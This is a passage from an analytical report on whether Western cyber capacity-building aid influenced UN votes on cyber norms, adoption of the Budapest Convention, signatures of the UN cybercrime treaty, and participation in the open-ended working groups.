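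The regressions compare countries at one point in time, so they cannot prove that more science would produce better cybersecurity. The 2014 index also counts research projects and education programmes, so the outcome overlaps a little with the explanation. More importantly for donors, aid was not one of the eleven factors. The study suggests that capacity grows out of universities and a technically trained workforce, which take decades to build. If so, a typical cyber project may change a ministry's skills without much effect on the country's overall capacity.

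Greater capacity also does not lead states to take one particular side in the UN dispute. China, Russia, the United States and Singapore all have high capacity, but in 2018 China and Russia voted against the American resolution, the United States voted against the Russian one, and Singapore voted for both.

### The two resolutions of 2018

On 5 December 2018 the Assembly adopted the Russian-led resolution, which set up the first OEWG, by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications*, 2018). On 22 December it adopted the American-led resolution, which set up the sixth GGE, by 138 votes to 12, with 16 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Advancing responsible State behaviour in cyberspace in the context of international security*, 2018).

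At least 64 states voted yes both times, since there were 119 + 138 = 257 yes votes and the UN has 193 members. The exact figure is in the full voting lists, which van Tienhoven reproduces.

| Votes on the two resolutions of 2018 | States |
|---|---|
| Yes to both | 77 |
| Yes to the American text, no to the Russian | 46 |
| Yes to the Russian text, no to the American | 12 |
| Abstained on or missed at least one | 58 |

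Only 58 states opposed either text, and all of them voted for the other. The largest group, 40 percent of UN members, voted for both. APC, a network of civil society organisations that works on internet policy, overstated this shortly afterwards when it wrote that most members had supported both texts, but it was right that many governments did not see the two initiatives as alternatives.

Governments had reasons to support both texts. Both built on the earlier expert reports and made room for capacity building. In the Russian text, states declared that providing such help on request was "essential for international security". A government that wanted to take part in the talks could vote for the OEWG and still see some use in another GGE. A yes vote also committed a government to very little, since it set up talks without binding anyone to a rule.

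Some of the Russian text was contentious. It restated the expert norms with changes, adding for instance that states should substantiate accusations of wrongful acts, and it affirmed a right and duty to combat "false or distorted news". Western governments objected that Russia was distorting norms that states had already agreed to. But a government could vote yes whether it liked these passages, disliked them or had barely noticed them, so researchers who treat support for the text as support for Russia's view of the internet are likely to misread many states. Van Tienhoven's classification, based on five cyber votes, puts Kenya, Indonesia and Singapore in a "sovereign and controlled" camp, although all three also voted for the American resolution.

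Sponsorship did not predict a state's final vote much better. A UN General Assembly report on the committee stage lists five states that sponsored both drafts: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Guinea, Malawi, Samoa and Sierra Leone. In December, only Guinea and Sierra Leone voted for both. Malawi abstained on the American text, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Samoa did not vote on it.

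Some delegates regretted having to vote on two similar drafts, according to a United Nations press account of the committee meeting. From 1998 to 2016 the Assembly had usually adopted Russia's annual resolution by consensus, so the 2018 votes reflected a split between the sponsors more than a new division among the other members.

### From rival votes back to consensus

Support for the Russian approach looked weaker two years later. In December 2020 the Assembly adopted another Russian-led resolution, which set up the second OEWG before the first had finished. The vote was 92 in favour and 50 against, with 21 abstaining and 30 not voting. An American-backed resolution on the expert process passed by a wider margin that year.

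The fall from 119 to 92 was the net result of shifts in both directions. Thirty-five states that had supported the Russian text in 2018 did not support the one in 2020. Of these, 19 did not vote, 15 abstained, and only Colombia voted no. Eight states that had abstained or not voted in 2018 voted yes in 2020: Botswana, Chad, Gabon, Kiribati, Rwanda, Senegal, Tonga and Uzbekistan. Kiribati, Rwanda, Senegal and Tonga were among the undecided states that had received the most cyber projects from Western donors.

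Few of the defecting states seem to have adopted the Western position. States may have thought it premature to create a new group while the old one was still meeting, and the Assembly voted on New Year's Eve, when delegations were short-staffed. The number of absent states had also risen as the holidays approached in 2018, from 14 on 5 December to 27 on 22 December.

Chile, Moldova, South Korea and Turkey moved from abstention to opposition. With Colombia, there were five new opponents. Aid explains these five votes poorly, because South Korea is a donor and van Tienhoven found no cyber projects for Moldova on Cybil. Moldova's close ties to the European Union through the Eastern Partnership might explain its vote instead.

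In 2021 Russia and the United States jointly sponsored a single resolution, which the Assembly adopted without a vote. Competing resolutions returned after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In both 2022 and 2023, states voted on one text from Russia and another from France and its partners, who wanted a permanent "programme of action" to help states carry out the existing norms. All four texts passed, and the French-led ones had larger majorities.

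In 2024 and 2025, states returned to consensus through an institutional compromise that created the Global Mechanism. They had not settled the 2017 legal dispute, so the end of contested votes is not evidence that recipients or donors had come to agree about the law.

### How six large recipients voted

The table below compares six states that had received many cyber projects. The project counts come from van Tienhoven and cover the projects that Cybil listed from donor countries in November 2021.

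| State | Recorded projects | Russian text, 2018 | American text, 2018 | Russian text, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 22 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Papua New Guinea | Many, mostly Australian | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 7 to 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colombia | 7 to 13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Georgia | 7 to 13 | No | Yes | No |
| Ukraine | 7 to 13 | No | Yes | No |

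Large recipients of cyber aid had widely different voting records. Georgia and Ukraine sided with their Western donors each time, but both had fought Russia and wanted closer ties with the European Union, which probably explains their votes better than training courses do. Bosnia and Herzegovina had a similar number of projects from many of the same European donors but supported Russia's text twice. The Philippines had more projects than any other undecided state and also voted yes throughout.

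Colombia is the only one of the six that changed its vote, and it moved towards the position of its donors, which included Canada, Estonia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. This is consistent with the idea that aid wins votes, but Colombia also joined the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2020, and had long had close ties to the United States. To attribute the change to aid, a researcher would need evidence from inside the Colombian government, such as a record showing that an official changed the voting instructions after receiving legal advice.

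The table rules out a simple rule that heavy aid delivers votes, but it can't show whether aid made a small difference, because nobody knows how these states would have voted without it. Some of the projects may have started after the 2020 vote. The Philippines' listed donors included China and Cambodia on one side and Australia, Japan and the United States on the other, so it is unclear which way aid should have moved its vote.

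A larger group shows a similar pattern. Van Tienhoven identifies 21 undecided states that received many projects compared with others that voted like them. Ten of these voted for the Russian text in 2018 and nine did so in 2020, and none voted against it in either year. Support across the whole Assembly fell by almost a quarter over the same period, so the heavily aided states moved away from Russia's text slightly less than the rest. This is not a fair test, because Van Tienhoven used these same votes to decide which states were undecided, and a recipient that had firmly joined the Western side would have been excluded.

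Donors may not have been trying to win votes. Van Tienhoven interviewed twelve officials from the foreign ministries of Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and concluded that changing a recipient's position on internet governance was never the only motive or even a priority. The ministries chose the interviewees, and few diplomats would admit to buying votes, so the interviews are weak evidence on their own. The pattern of projects gives the conclusion some support, since Australia concentrated on the Pacific, European donors on eastern Europe and Africa, and Spain had historical ties to Colombia.

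Undecided states received more projects than states that already agreed with the West, which could mean that donors were trying to win their support. Poverty explains the difference equally well, since many undecided states are developing countries with weak defences. Van Tienhoven did not count the aid that went to the 78 states in the "sovereign and controlled" camp, so it is impossible to tell whether donors favoured states for being undecided or for being poor.

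### What research on other aid has found

Scholars have studied the link between aid and UN votes for decades, mostly by looking at American aid in general. *Understanding Vote Switching in the UN*, by Heraty and Kilby, reviews this work and cites Wang (1999), Dreher and colleagues (2008), and Carter and Stone (2015) for evidence that the United States has bought General Assembly votes with bilateral aid. Other scholars have found similar patterns with World Bank and International Monetary Fund money. Brazys and Dukalskis examined how China draws governments towards its position when the Assembly votes repeatedly on the same issue.

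The United States has linked aid to votes fairly openly. Since 1983, US law has required the State Department to list each year's important votes, and USAID had to consider how countries voted on them when it allocated aid. Governments therefore knew which votes mattered to the United States. On average, they voted with it more often on these than on others.

Dreher and Jensen (2013) found that new leaders often moved their country closer to the United States on important votes, and much less so on the rest. Heraty and Kilby favour the explanation that Washington cuts aid to punish particular leaders for defying it, and their successors want the aid restored. A government that had come to share American views would presumably also show it on the votes Washington was not tracking.

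Votes that a donor buys are poor evidence of shared norms. Brazys and Panke found that poorer and more aid-dependent states were more likely to change position repeatedly on the same resolution. If a government switches sides when its funding changes, other states have little reason to rely on its promises about cyber operations.

These findings may also not apply to cyber aid, because the studies mostly concern large flows of general aid that matter to a leader's budget. A cyber project may consist of a few advisers and a training course, and losing it might barely affect the budget. Cyber aid more plausibly influences the one or two diplomats who follow the subject. The Women in Cyber Fellowship, which Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom founded, offers the clearest opportunity for such influence. Its fellows attend the UN talks for their own governments,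 and van Tienhoven notes that they directly influence how those governments shape and vote on cyber resolutions.

Voting records can also mislead because states miss votes for different reasons. Panke (2014) found that small missions miss votes because they lack staff, but Morse and Coggins (2024) argue that some weak states stay away on purpose when great powers disagree. An abstention is public and may annoy both sides, whereas each side can imagine that an absent state would have supported it. Morse and Coggins suspect this motive when a state misses some votes but takes part in others on the same day.

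The committee stage in 2018 fits their description, since both cyber drafts came up at one meeting. Ten states voted for one draft and missed the vote on the other. Six of them supported the Russian draft: Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Suriname, Timor-Leste, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. All except Timor-Leste had sponsored it, so they may have preferred not to oppose the United States openly. Afghanistan, the Republic of the Congo, the Marshall Islands and Micronesia supported the American draft and missed the vote on the Russian one. Some absences were presumably accidental. The Democratic Republic of the Congo missed both votes and later told the UN that it had meant to support both drafts.

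If aid affects votes, it may lead governments to abstain or miss a vote rather than vote yes. A donor that persuades a friendly government to stay away from a vote gains something, but neither has agreed to a norm.

### What a direct test would need

No study appears to have tested whether cyber aid changes votes on state conduct in cyberspace. Van Tienhoven mapped both the aid and the votes, but to study where donors send their money. Calderaro and Craig did not study votes. A proper test is possible but would need better records than donors now publish.

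Researchers would need each project's start and end dates, cost, subject and donor. The subject matters because help with norms or international law should affect these votes more than help with a police laboratory. They would also need at least rough data on Chinese and Russian aid. Otherwise, a state that receives help from both sides would appear to be responding to the West alone.

The study should cover every contested cyber resolution from 2018 to 2023, record yes, no, abstention and absence separately, and include the corrections that delegations submit after a vote. Heraty and Kilby use a database of 7,137 roll calls between 1960 and 2024 that records both the original and the corrected votes. The study would also use votes on unrelated subjects, such as fisheries or decolonisation, to check whether aid recipients were voting more like the donor in general.

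The comparison should follow the same states over time, starting before they received aid. Researchers could examine more closely whether training changed a delegation's instructions if they had records of which diplomats took a fellowship and when those diplomats began handling cyber issues. They could also compare successful applicants for a programme with those who narrowly missed a place.

The American aid cuts of 2025 came just as states returned to adopting their main cyber texts by consensus, so there are no recorded votes on those texts to compare. The cuts might otherwise have made a good natural experiment, because many recipients lost aid for reasons unrelated to their cyber votes. If aid had been sustaining their support, that support should have weakened afterwards. To test this without votes, researchers would have to look for changes in what the affected governments say in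 the talks, the legal positions they publish and the treaties they sign.

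## Cybercrime treaties: training tied to the Budapest Convention

Voting for a resolution on state conduct commits a government to little, but a state that joins a cybercrime treaty has to rewrite parts of its criminal law and help foreign police collect evidence. Cybercrime is also the field in which donors have tied aid most closely to one set of rules. For more than twenty years the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the EU, has trained officials around the world on the basis of its own treaty, the Budapest Convention. Western governments promoted this kind of training as a better option than the UN treaty that Russia wanted. If aid leads states to accept a donor's rules, the effect should be easiest to find in cybercrime.

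### What the Convention asks of a state

The Council of Europe adopted the Convention on Cybercrime in 2001. According to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe adopts convention on cybercrime*, it was the first international treaty on the subject and deals with computer fraud, child exploitation, copyright infringement and breaches of network security. Each party makes such acts crimes under its own law, gives its police powers to secure electronic evidence, subject to safeguards, and keeps a contact point that other parties can reach at any hour.

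States outside Europe can join by invitation. A government first asks to join, and its invitation expires after some years if it has not acceded. Parties can also sign a newer protocol, open since 2022, that would let police obtain some data directly from service providers abroad. By June 2026, the protocol had four of the five ratifications it needs to take effect.

### What the training delivers, and to whom

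Much of the training outside Europe runs through three successive projects called Global Action on Cybercrime, or GLACY, which the EU largely funds.

| Project | Period | Budget | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLACY | 2013 to 2016 | €3.35 million | Seven countries in Africa and the Asia-Pacific |
| GLACY+ | From 2016 | €18.9 million | 17 countries, now including Latin America |
| GLACY-e | 2023 to 2028 | €13.3 million | 26 selected countries, with eight regional hubs |

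The 17 GLACY+ countries listed on the Cybil Portal are Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Ghana, Mauritius, Morocco, Nigeria, Paraguay, the Philippines, Senegal, Sri Lanka and Tonga. Legal experts comment on the countries' draft laws, and the police organisation INTERPOL trains investigators. Judges and prosecutors take courses that the projects try to build into national academies so that the teaching continues after the funding ends.

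An office in Bucharest has run these projects since 2014, along with regional ones for the Balkans, eastern Europe and the southern Mediterranean. In its activity report for 2025, the Council of Europe (2026) counts some 2,700 activities for about 140 countries since the office opened. The office had 47 staff and seven projects worth €40.8 million over several years, which is modest for a worldwide programme. The United States, which helps fund one of the seven, paused its contribution in January 2025 and lifted the pause six weeks later, but the project still has no secure funding beyond 2026.

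Any state may ask the office for advice on its legislation. The office gives priority for further help to states that are parties to the convention or have been invited to join. A government that wants its judges trained therefore has a reason to apply for membership. This is a mild and open form of conditionality.

### How membership and laws have spread

The Budapest Convention had 41 parties in 2013 and 77 at the end of 2024 (Council of Europe, 2025). By June 2026 it had 82 (Council of Europe, *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime*, 2026). The next table also includes states that had only signed the convention or been invited to join it (Council of Europe, *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013*, 2026).

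| Region (UN members) | January 2013 | January 2018 | February 2020 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa (54) | 3 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Americas (35) | 8 | 11 | 12 | 18 |
| Asia (42) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Europe (48) | 43 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Oceania (14) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| All (193) | 57 | 71 | 74 | 97 |

More states have adopted laws like the Convention's than have joined it. In 2013, 70 states had criminal provisions that corresponded to most of the Convention's articles on offences, and by the end of 2025, 134 did. In Africa the number rose from 6 to 34. At least 53 of the 134 states are not parties to the Convention. These counts come from the office that runs the training, which calls its overview "cursory", but the increase is too large to be explained by classification errors.

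The timing of membership growth fits the training less well. Membership rose by only three between January 2018 and February 2020, while GLACY+ was running. It then rose by 23 in under six years, and the office notes a particularly large increase from 2022, when the substantive UN negotiations began. The office attributes the growth to its own support, the new protocol and the UN treaty.

Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart (2026) explain in *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* why a rival treaty might have helped the Budapest Convention. While states were still arguing about whether to negotiate at the UN, joining the convention looked like taking the Western side. Once the talks had begun, joining became a practical decision about police cooperation.

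This probably does not account for all the new members. Fourteen states acceded between December 2023 and May 2026. Five of them (Benin, Fiji, New Zealand, Tunisia and Vanuatu) had asked to join or been invited by the end of 2021, according to an independent evaluation for the Council of Europe (2023). The UN talks may have sped up these five accessions, but the states had mostly been persuaded before the substantive sessions started.

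### Trained countries compared with others

Here too, almost every state has received some help. By the end of 2025, 186 of the 193 UN members had taken part in at least one of the Council of Europe's cybercrime activities. The records still allow a comparison between countries that received a lot of help and those that received less.

Eight of the 17 GLACY+ countries are in Africa, and seven of them were parties to the Budapest Convention by the end of 2025, compared with six of the other 46 African states. In Latin America and the Caribbean, all six GLACY+ countries were parties, compared with five of the other 27 states. Burkina Faso, the one African GLACY+ country that was not a party, reported changing its law and had been invited to join, but it is no longer listed among the invited states and has signed the UN treaty.

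Selection could produce most of this gap. The Council of Europe's *Global Action on Cybercrime (GLACY)* describes the first project as a resource for states "prepared to implement" the Convention. GLACY-e selected only countries that had already joined or had asked to join and received an invitation, according to the Council of Europe's *Global Action on Cybercrime Enhanced* (2025). Sri Lanka became a party in 2015, before GLACY+ began. The 25 new parties that the Council of Europe lists as part of the "impact" of the GLACY projects from 2016 to 2024 include many governments that came to it because they wanted to join.

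The gap nearly disappears in data on legal change. The 2023 evaluators gathered reports from 41 countries, all parties or observers to the Convention, on whether they had changed their laws to match it. Twelve of the 13 GLACY+ countries had done so, as had 25 of the other 28. The second group is a poor control group because it mixes rich countries such as Japan and Switzerland with recipients of other Council of Europe projects, such as Ukraine. Still, most of these states, which were already committed to the Convention, changed their laws whether or not they took part in GLACY.

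The evaluators then used qualitative comparative analysis to find which combinations of ten conditions, including aid, media coverage and pressure from civil society, went with legal change. Aid and assessment by the Council of Europe were "very relevant" but not enough by themselves. Media coverage and a place for cybercrime in national policy mattered most alongside them, and some countries changed their laws without the aid. Only four of the 41 countries (Argentina, Costa Rica, Germany and Panama) had failed to change their laws, so the evaluators had few failures to compare against when working out what success requires.

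There is even less evidence on conduct, which matters because a new law does little if police never use it. The nine projects active between 2018 and 2021 had a combined budget of €50.6 million, and the evaluators credited them with 30 changes in legislation, four in policy and one in working practice. Six of the nine were unfinished, so the final figures may be better.

The training can still help. The office reports that some governments hold back cybercrime laws until they have people who can apply them, and that drafts elsewhere stall for years or are abandoned. For these governments, help with drafting and training may determine when they join, or whether they join at all. It probably does less to bring in governments that are reluctant to join. In Asia, 36 of 42 states have taken part in the office's activities, but only eight have joined, signed or been invited to join. Ireland has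 signed the Convention but never ratified it, and a lack of training is presumably not the reason.

### Russia's rival treaty

Russian delegates helped draft the Budapest Convention, but Russia rejected it. Russia objected to a provision that, in its view, weakened a state's control over evidence on its own territory. Russia and China told non-aligned governments that the Convention served Western interests, regardless of the merits of its articles.

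At a UN crime congress in Brazil in 2010, Russia openly called for a new global treaty. According to Pavlova and colleagues, Western states replied that capacity building and practical implementation were the urgent need, and that years of negotiation would only produce a parallel instrument. Painter, a co-author, later served as the top American cyber diplomat, so this is close to a participant's account. If capacity building could substitute for a new treaty, as the Western donors' reply implied, recipients should have lost interest in one.

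In November 2018 the General Assembly's Third Committee, which handles social and human rights questions, adopted a Russian resolution on the criminal use of ICTs by 85 votes to 55, with 29 abstentions. New America's *Breaking Down the Vote on Russia's New Cybercrime Resolution at the UN* (2018) lists India, Brazil and Nigeria among those in favour. In December 2019 the full Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to open treaty negotiations, giving Russia a win with the support of about two-fifths of UN members.

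Russia then lost much of its control over the talks when states voted on the rules of procedure in May 2021. It wanted decisions to need only a simple majority, but Brazil proposed a two-thirds threshold. Walker, writing for the Global Initiative, a research group on organised crime, reports that Brazil won by 88 votes to 42, with 32 abstentions. The coalition of 2019 would have passed a text under Russia's rule, but the 60 states that voted no that year could have blocked it under Brazil's.

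Negotiators met in eight sessions between 2022 and 2024, and the Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024. Russia's first draft would have banned incitement to "extremist" activity and the use of data to mislead people. The final text covers a much narrower set of crimes and largely follows the Budapest Convention, but omits the provisions Russia most disliked. The Council of Europe likewise says most of its articles are adapted from the Budapest Convention and two older UN treaties, on organised crime and corruption. *The Hanoi Convention* (2025), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, calls the treaty "Russian-drafted", which describes the first draft better than the final text. Russia intends to ratify the treaty only with reservations, as Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* explains.

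### How trained states voted and signed

Several countries that received training tied to the Budapest Convention backed Russia when the donors were asking states not to. All eight countries in this table were GLACY+ countries and are now parties to the Convention.

| Country | Recorded votes | Signed the UN treaty by late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | For the Russian resolution in 2018; proposed the two-thirds rule in 2021 | Yes |
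| Costa Rica | Abstained in 2018 | Yes |
| Mauritius | With Russia on at least one amendment in 2021 | Yes |
| Morocco | For the Russian resolution in 2018 | Yes |
| Nigeria | For the Russian resolution in 2018; for the two-thirds rule in 2021 | Yes |
| Paraguay | Abstained in 2018 | No |
| Senegal | With Russia on at least one amendment in 2021 | No |
| Sri Lanka | With Russia on at least one amendment in 2021 | Yes |

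The most telling case is Morocco, which joined the Budapest Convention in June 2018 after taking part in GLACY and voted for Russia's resolution five months later. What its officials had learned about the Convention did not convince Morocco that no other treaty was needed. Mauritius, Senegal and Sri Lanka were also parties to the Convention by the time they sided with Russia in 2021.

Single votes are limited evidence because, as New America points out, delegations without cyber specialists tend to vote with their usual diplomatic group. Ukraine and Georgia voted against Russia here too, probably for the same reasons as in the votes on state conduct.

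The UN treaty opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025 and gained 72 signatories in two days. In May 2026 Pavlova and colleagues wrote that momentum was slowing and named India, Indonesia, Mexico, Germany, Japan and Canada as major economies that were holding back. Four of the six had signed by the end of September. By early December the total was 96, according to Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026). The United States still has not signed. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the treaty, which needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

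The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* records signatures up to 25 September 2026, which can be matched against the lists of Budapest parties and GLACY+ countries. Twelve of the 17 GLACY+ countries (71 percent) had signed the UN treaty, compared with 48 percent of all UN members. Of the 82 Budapest parties, 43 (52 percent) had signed, compared with 45 percent of the 111 other UN members. So membership of the donors' treaty did not keep states from signing the rival one, and heavily trained states were more likely to sign it than UN members overall.

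By then, though, governments could sign without defying the donors. The EU, which pays for most of the training, signed in Hanoi, as did France and the United Kingdom. The votes of 2018 to 2021 are better evidence of whether training had persuaded governments, because the donors and Russia were then asking them for opposite things.

### Human rights objections

Critics of the UN treaty worry about how governments will use the police powers it gives them. It obliges states to help one another obtain electronic evidence, and some of those states treat criticism of the government as a crime. FDD argues that the treaty's human rights clauses defer too much to state sovereignty. HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with ethical hackers, warned that the treaty has no exemption for researchers who break into systems in good faith to find weaknesses. States have also not settled how far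 civil society groups may take part in the body that will oversee the treaty. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that states failed to agree on the body's rules of procedure in January 2026.

Defenders answer that democracies did better by negotiating than they would have by staying away. Russia's proposals on speech failed, and the Council of Europe believes the text contains the minimum safeguards needed for cooperation, although it expects trouble in applying them. The treaty also allows cooperation with states that would never join a European convention. The Global Initiative thinks the turnout in Hanoi reflected the real opportunities many of these states see in the treaty.

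### Workable law or a failed campaign

One reading of this history is that training spread a workable body of law, and many states then accepted two compatible treaties. The growth in matching laws and the UN text itself support this reading. The Bucharest office paid for experts from Budapest parties and from invited states to attend each UN negotiating session, to keep the new treaty consistent with the old one. This was capacity building aimed directly at an agreed text, and the text came out much as the office had hoped. It is hard to say how much the experts contributed, because Western governments also sent capable negotiators and had a veto under the two-thirds rule.

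A less flattering reading is that the training failed to do what Western governments wanted. They had presented capacity building as a reason not to negotiate a new treaty, but after years of it, recipients such as Morocco, Brazil and Nigeria helped Russia win the 2018 vote. This reading fits the votes better, and it also fits the motives of many developing countries. According to Pavlova and colleagues, they came to the UN talks because the new treaty promised them more help against cybercrime. They still wanted more help after years of aid, and Russia could appeal to that demand as well as anyone.

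On balance, the training seems to have influenced what governments wrote into their criminal codes much more than how they voted at the UN. A justice ministry can copy a good definition of computer fraud from the Budapest Convention while the foreign ministry votes with the Non-Aligned Movement, and neither has to see a contradiction.

The promised help may now be harder to deliver. The United States has cut several cyber aid programmes and has no plans to join the UN treaty, although American companies hold much of the evidence that foreign police need. Pavlova and colleagues expect that Russia and China could provide training instead. The Council of Europe's Bucharest office also wants to provide it. *Proposals for new capacity building projects on cybercrime and e-evidence in 2026/2027* (Council of Europe, 2025) lists support for the UN treaty among the office's priorities, with a focus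 on safeguards and consistency with the Budapest Convention.

For now a state can belong to both treaties with little difficulty because they overlap heavily. That could change in January 2027, when governments meet to consider a protocol to the UN treaty. Russia has proposed adding extremism and offences involving historical content, and China wants to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information with AI. The EU, Norway, the United Kingdom and New Zealand want proof of a gap in existing law before states add any new crime. If the broader proposals succeed, trainers from Bucharest and trainers from Moscow would teach different law under the same UN treaty, the kind of split Homburger feared.

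## The UN's open-ended working groups, 2019 to 2025: more states speaking, no new norms

Talks on how states should behave in cyberspace are harder than the cybercrime treaty negotiations were, because the rules apply to the negotiators' own armies and intelligence services rather than to criminals. From 2019, every UN member could take part in these talks through two open-ended working groups. Donors paid for diplomats from small and developing states to attend, and more states spoke over time. If better-prepared delegations bring governments closer to agreement on norms, the effect should appear in these talks.

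### Two reports in 2021

The rival resolutions of 2018 created two UN groups on the same subject, the first OEWG, which was open to all member states, and the sixth GGE, which was limited to a few experts. Both finished with consensus reports in 2021.

In the OEWG, states reaffirmed the eleven norms of 2015 and wrote down principles for capacity building. Help should be sustainable, focused on results and based on evidence. It should also be politically neutral, transparent and accountable, respect the recipient's sovereignty, and come "without conditions". According to Makumane and Martynova, states also wanted it to be reciprocal and to flow between developing countries as well as from rich countries to poor ones. States probably accepted these principles easily because several terms were vague enough to suit everyone.

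The sixth GGE left the list of norms unchanged but added an explanation to each one. These explanations, which diplomats call the "additional layer of understanding", describe what states should do under each norm and suggest ways to do it. Kastelic notes that both groups accepted that states might develop further norms later.

The General Assembly had already set the second OEWG's mandate in the Russian-led resolution of December 2020. The group was to develop the norms further "as a priority", find ways to implement them and, if necessary, change them or add new ones. Each side could therefore point to a part of the mandate that supported its position.

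### Four years of reports

The second group worked in four cycles, and each ended in a report that any state could have blocked.

| Report | On norms | On capacity building |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | States can develop new norms and implement the old ones in parallel | States repeat the 2021 principles and encourage one another to survey their needs |
| 2023 | They ask the chair to draft a checklist for implementing the eleven norms | They put the principles in an annex, ask the Secretariat to map existing programmes and keep discussing a portal |
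| 2024 | They annex the draft checklist and note proposals for new norms, but agree on none | They approve the portal and a regular global roundtable, and ask the Secretariat to study a voluntary fund |
| 2025 | They leave the checklist and any new norms to the permanent body | They give capacity building its own thematic group and keep discussing the fund |

Over these four years, states moved from setting principles for capacity building to creating institutions for it, but they left the experts' 2015 norms unchanged. Even on capacity building, they dropped the more ambitious proposals early. The 2022 report left out a UN focal point for assistance and a full calendar of programmes, although several delegations had wanted the UN to take on such tasks.

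India proposed the portal in March 2023, and states approved it in July 2024. It is to start as the website of the permanent body and gain further functions one at a time. One of these may be a catalogue, proposed by the Philippines, that would match countries' needs with offers of help. Brazil and India wanted a "one-stop shop". Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, the United States and Samoa, which receives aid, warned against duplicating what already exists.

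The most practical product was a directory of contacts, which has operated since May 2024. Meyer (2026), a former ambassador who advises the Swiss organisation ICT4Peace, writes that each state lists diplomats and technical experts whom other states can reach directly during an incident. Rival states could probably agree on the directory because it could help prevent a misunderstanding without settling any legal question. In this case the agreement came first and created the demand for training. Once states had agreed to set up the directory, they began asking for help to use it, and UN bodies organised a simulation exercise for the people listed.

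### The Women in Cyber Fellowship

Of all the donor support, the Women in Cyber Fellowship was the most directly connected to the talks. Australia's foreign ministry announced it in February 2020 with the four other founding governments (DFAT, 2020). Early- and mid-career women diplomats would join their own countries' delegations to the OEWG and receive training in multilateral negotiation. Germany and the United States later became sponsors.

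The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE) handles the fellowship's logistics. GFCE's *Women in International Security and Cyberspace Fellowship* lists more than 120 women participants from 55 small, developing or underrepresented states, across the OEWG and the cybercrime treaty talks. Sponsors support the fellows' attendance and arrange workshops around the sessions. In July 2022, according to Cybil Portal's *Women and International Security in Cyberspace Fellowship*, 24 women took an eight-part course in New York on drafting resolutions, cyber policy, leadership and UN negotiations. Before the December 2024 session, 47 fellows spent a day online practising how to draft statements and form national positions.

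Because the fellows speak for their governments, an effect on participation should be easier to find here than almost anywhere else.

### Who took the floor

The fullest record of the second group is UNIDIR's *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (2026). In its closing chapter, *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions*, Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026) counted the states that spoke in each session. The number rose from 77 in the first session to 88 in the last, with a peak of 92. Even at the peak, fewer than half of the UN's 193 members spoke in their own name. The count leaves out states that only aligned themselves with a group's statement, so it understates how many had a view on record.

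African states account for most of the growth in the number of states speaking. Between 10 and 12 of them spoke in seven of the eleven sessions, and 16, 18, 20 and 22 spoke in the other four. The increase began in 2023 or later. The number of Eastern European speakers rose a little, the Asia-Pacific number varied without a clear trend, and slightly fewer Latin American and Western states spoke towards the end. Even in the session with the most African speakers, about three in five of Africa's 54 UN members did not speak individually.

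Women gave 37 percent of the statements in the first session. Their share peaked at 55 percent in the sixth session, in December 2023, and stayed above half for the rest of the process.

Dominioni and Persi Paoli credit the fellowship with a "direct role" in both the geographical trend and the trend for women, but they do so in a single sentence and offer no test of the claim. UNIDIR also helped organise and design the fellows' training in 2025, so it is not a detached observer.

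It is still reasonable to infer that the fellowship programme raised women's share of statements. No more than 92 states spoke in any session, and there were 47 fellows in late 2024. If many of them spoke, the programme could account for much of the rise to the 53 percent that GFCE reports for the last session. But nobody has published how often the fellows spoke, and foreign ministries may have been sending more women anyway. Comparing delegations with and without a fellow would help show how much the programme contributed.

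The case that the fellowships led more states to speak is weaker. When a fellow reads out a statement that her male colleague would have read, women's share goes up but the number of states speaking does not. EU Cyber Direct's *Good Cyber Story* lists ten home countries for an early group of fellows, all in Asia and the Pacific, where the number of speakers hardly changed. These fellows may have raised participation before the count began in 2021, and later groups came from more regions. But African governments were also receiving other training in these years and preparing a common legal position, and either could have given them more to say.

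The effect seems to have continued in the permanent body. At its organisational session in March 2026, 34 of the 68 speakers were women, many of them attending through the fellowship, according to Digital Watch's *2nd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*.

### From speaking to changing the text

Some of the newer participants influenced the final report. Ghana wanted it to endorse security by design, which means building protection into a product from the start. Colombia, Fiji and the United Kingdom supported the idea, and the adopted text includes it, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*. Ghana has had a fellow at the talks, but that alone does not show that the fellowship contributed to the proposal.

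Capacity building may have changed what governments were willing to say about international law. Nineteen states submitted a joint paper with proposed wording for the final report on how the law applies in cyberspace. They included Australia, Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands, Egypt, Kiribati and Moldova, as well as five of the ten countries on the early list of fellows (Fiji, Papua New Guinea, Thailand, Vanuatu and Vietnam). Thailand, which had told the group how much it gained from training in international law, also declared a national position during these years.

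This is the best evidence from the OEWG that donors and recipients can come to agree on a contested subject. It is far from conclusive, because the other five countries on the list did not join the paper, and Australia may have recruited partners it already worked with in the Pacific. Still, Egypt and Vietnam do not usually follow Western countries on security, so donor pressure alone probably does not explain the whole group.

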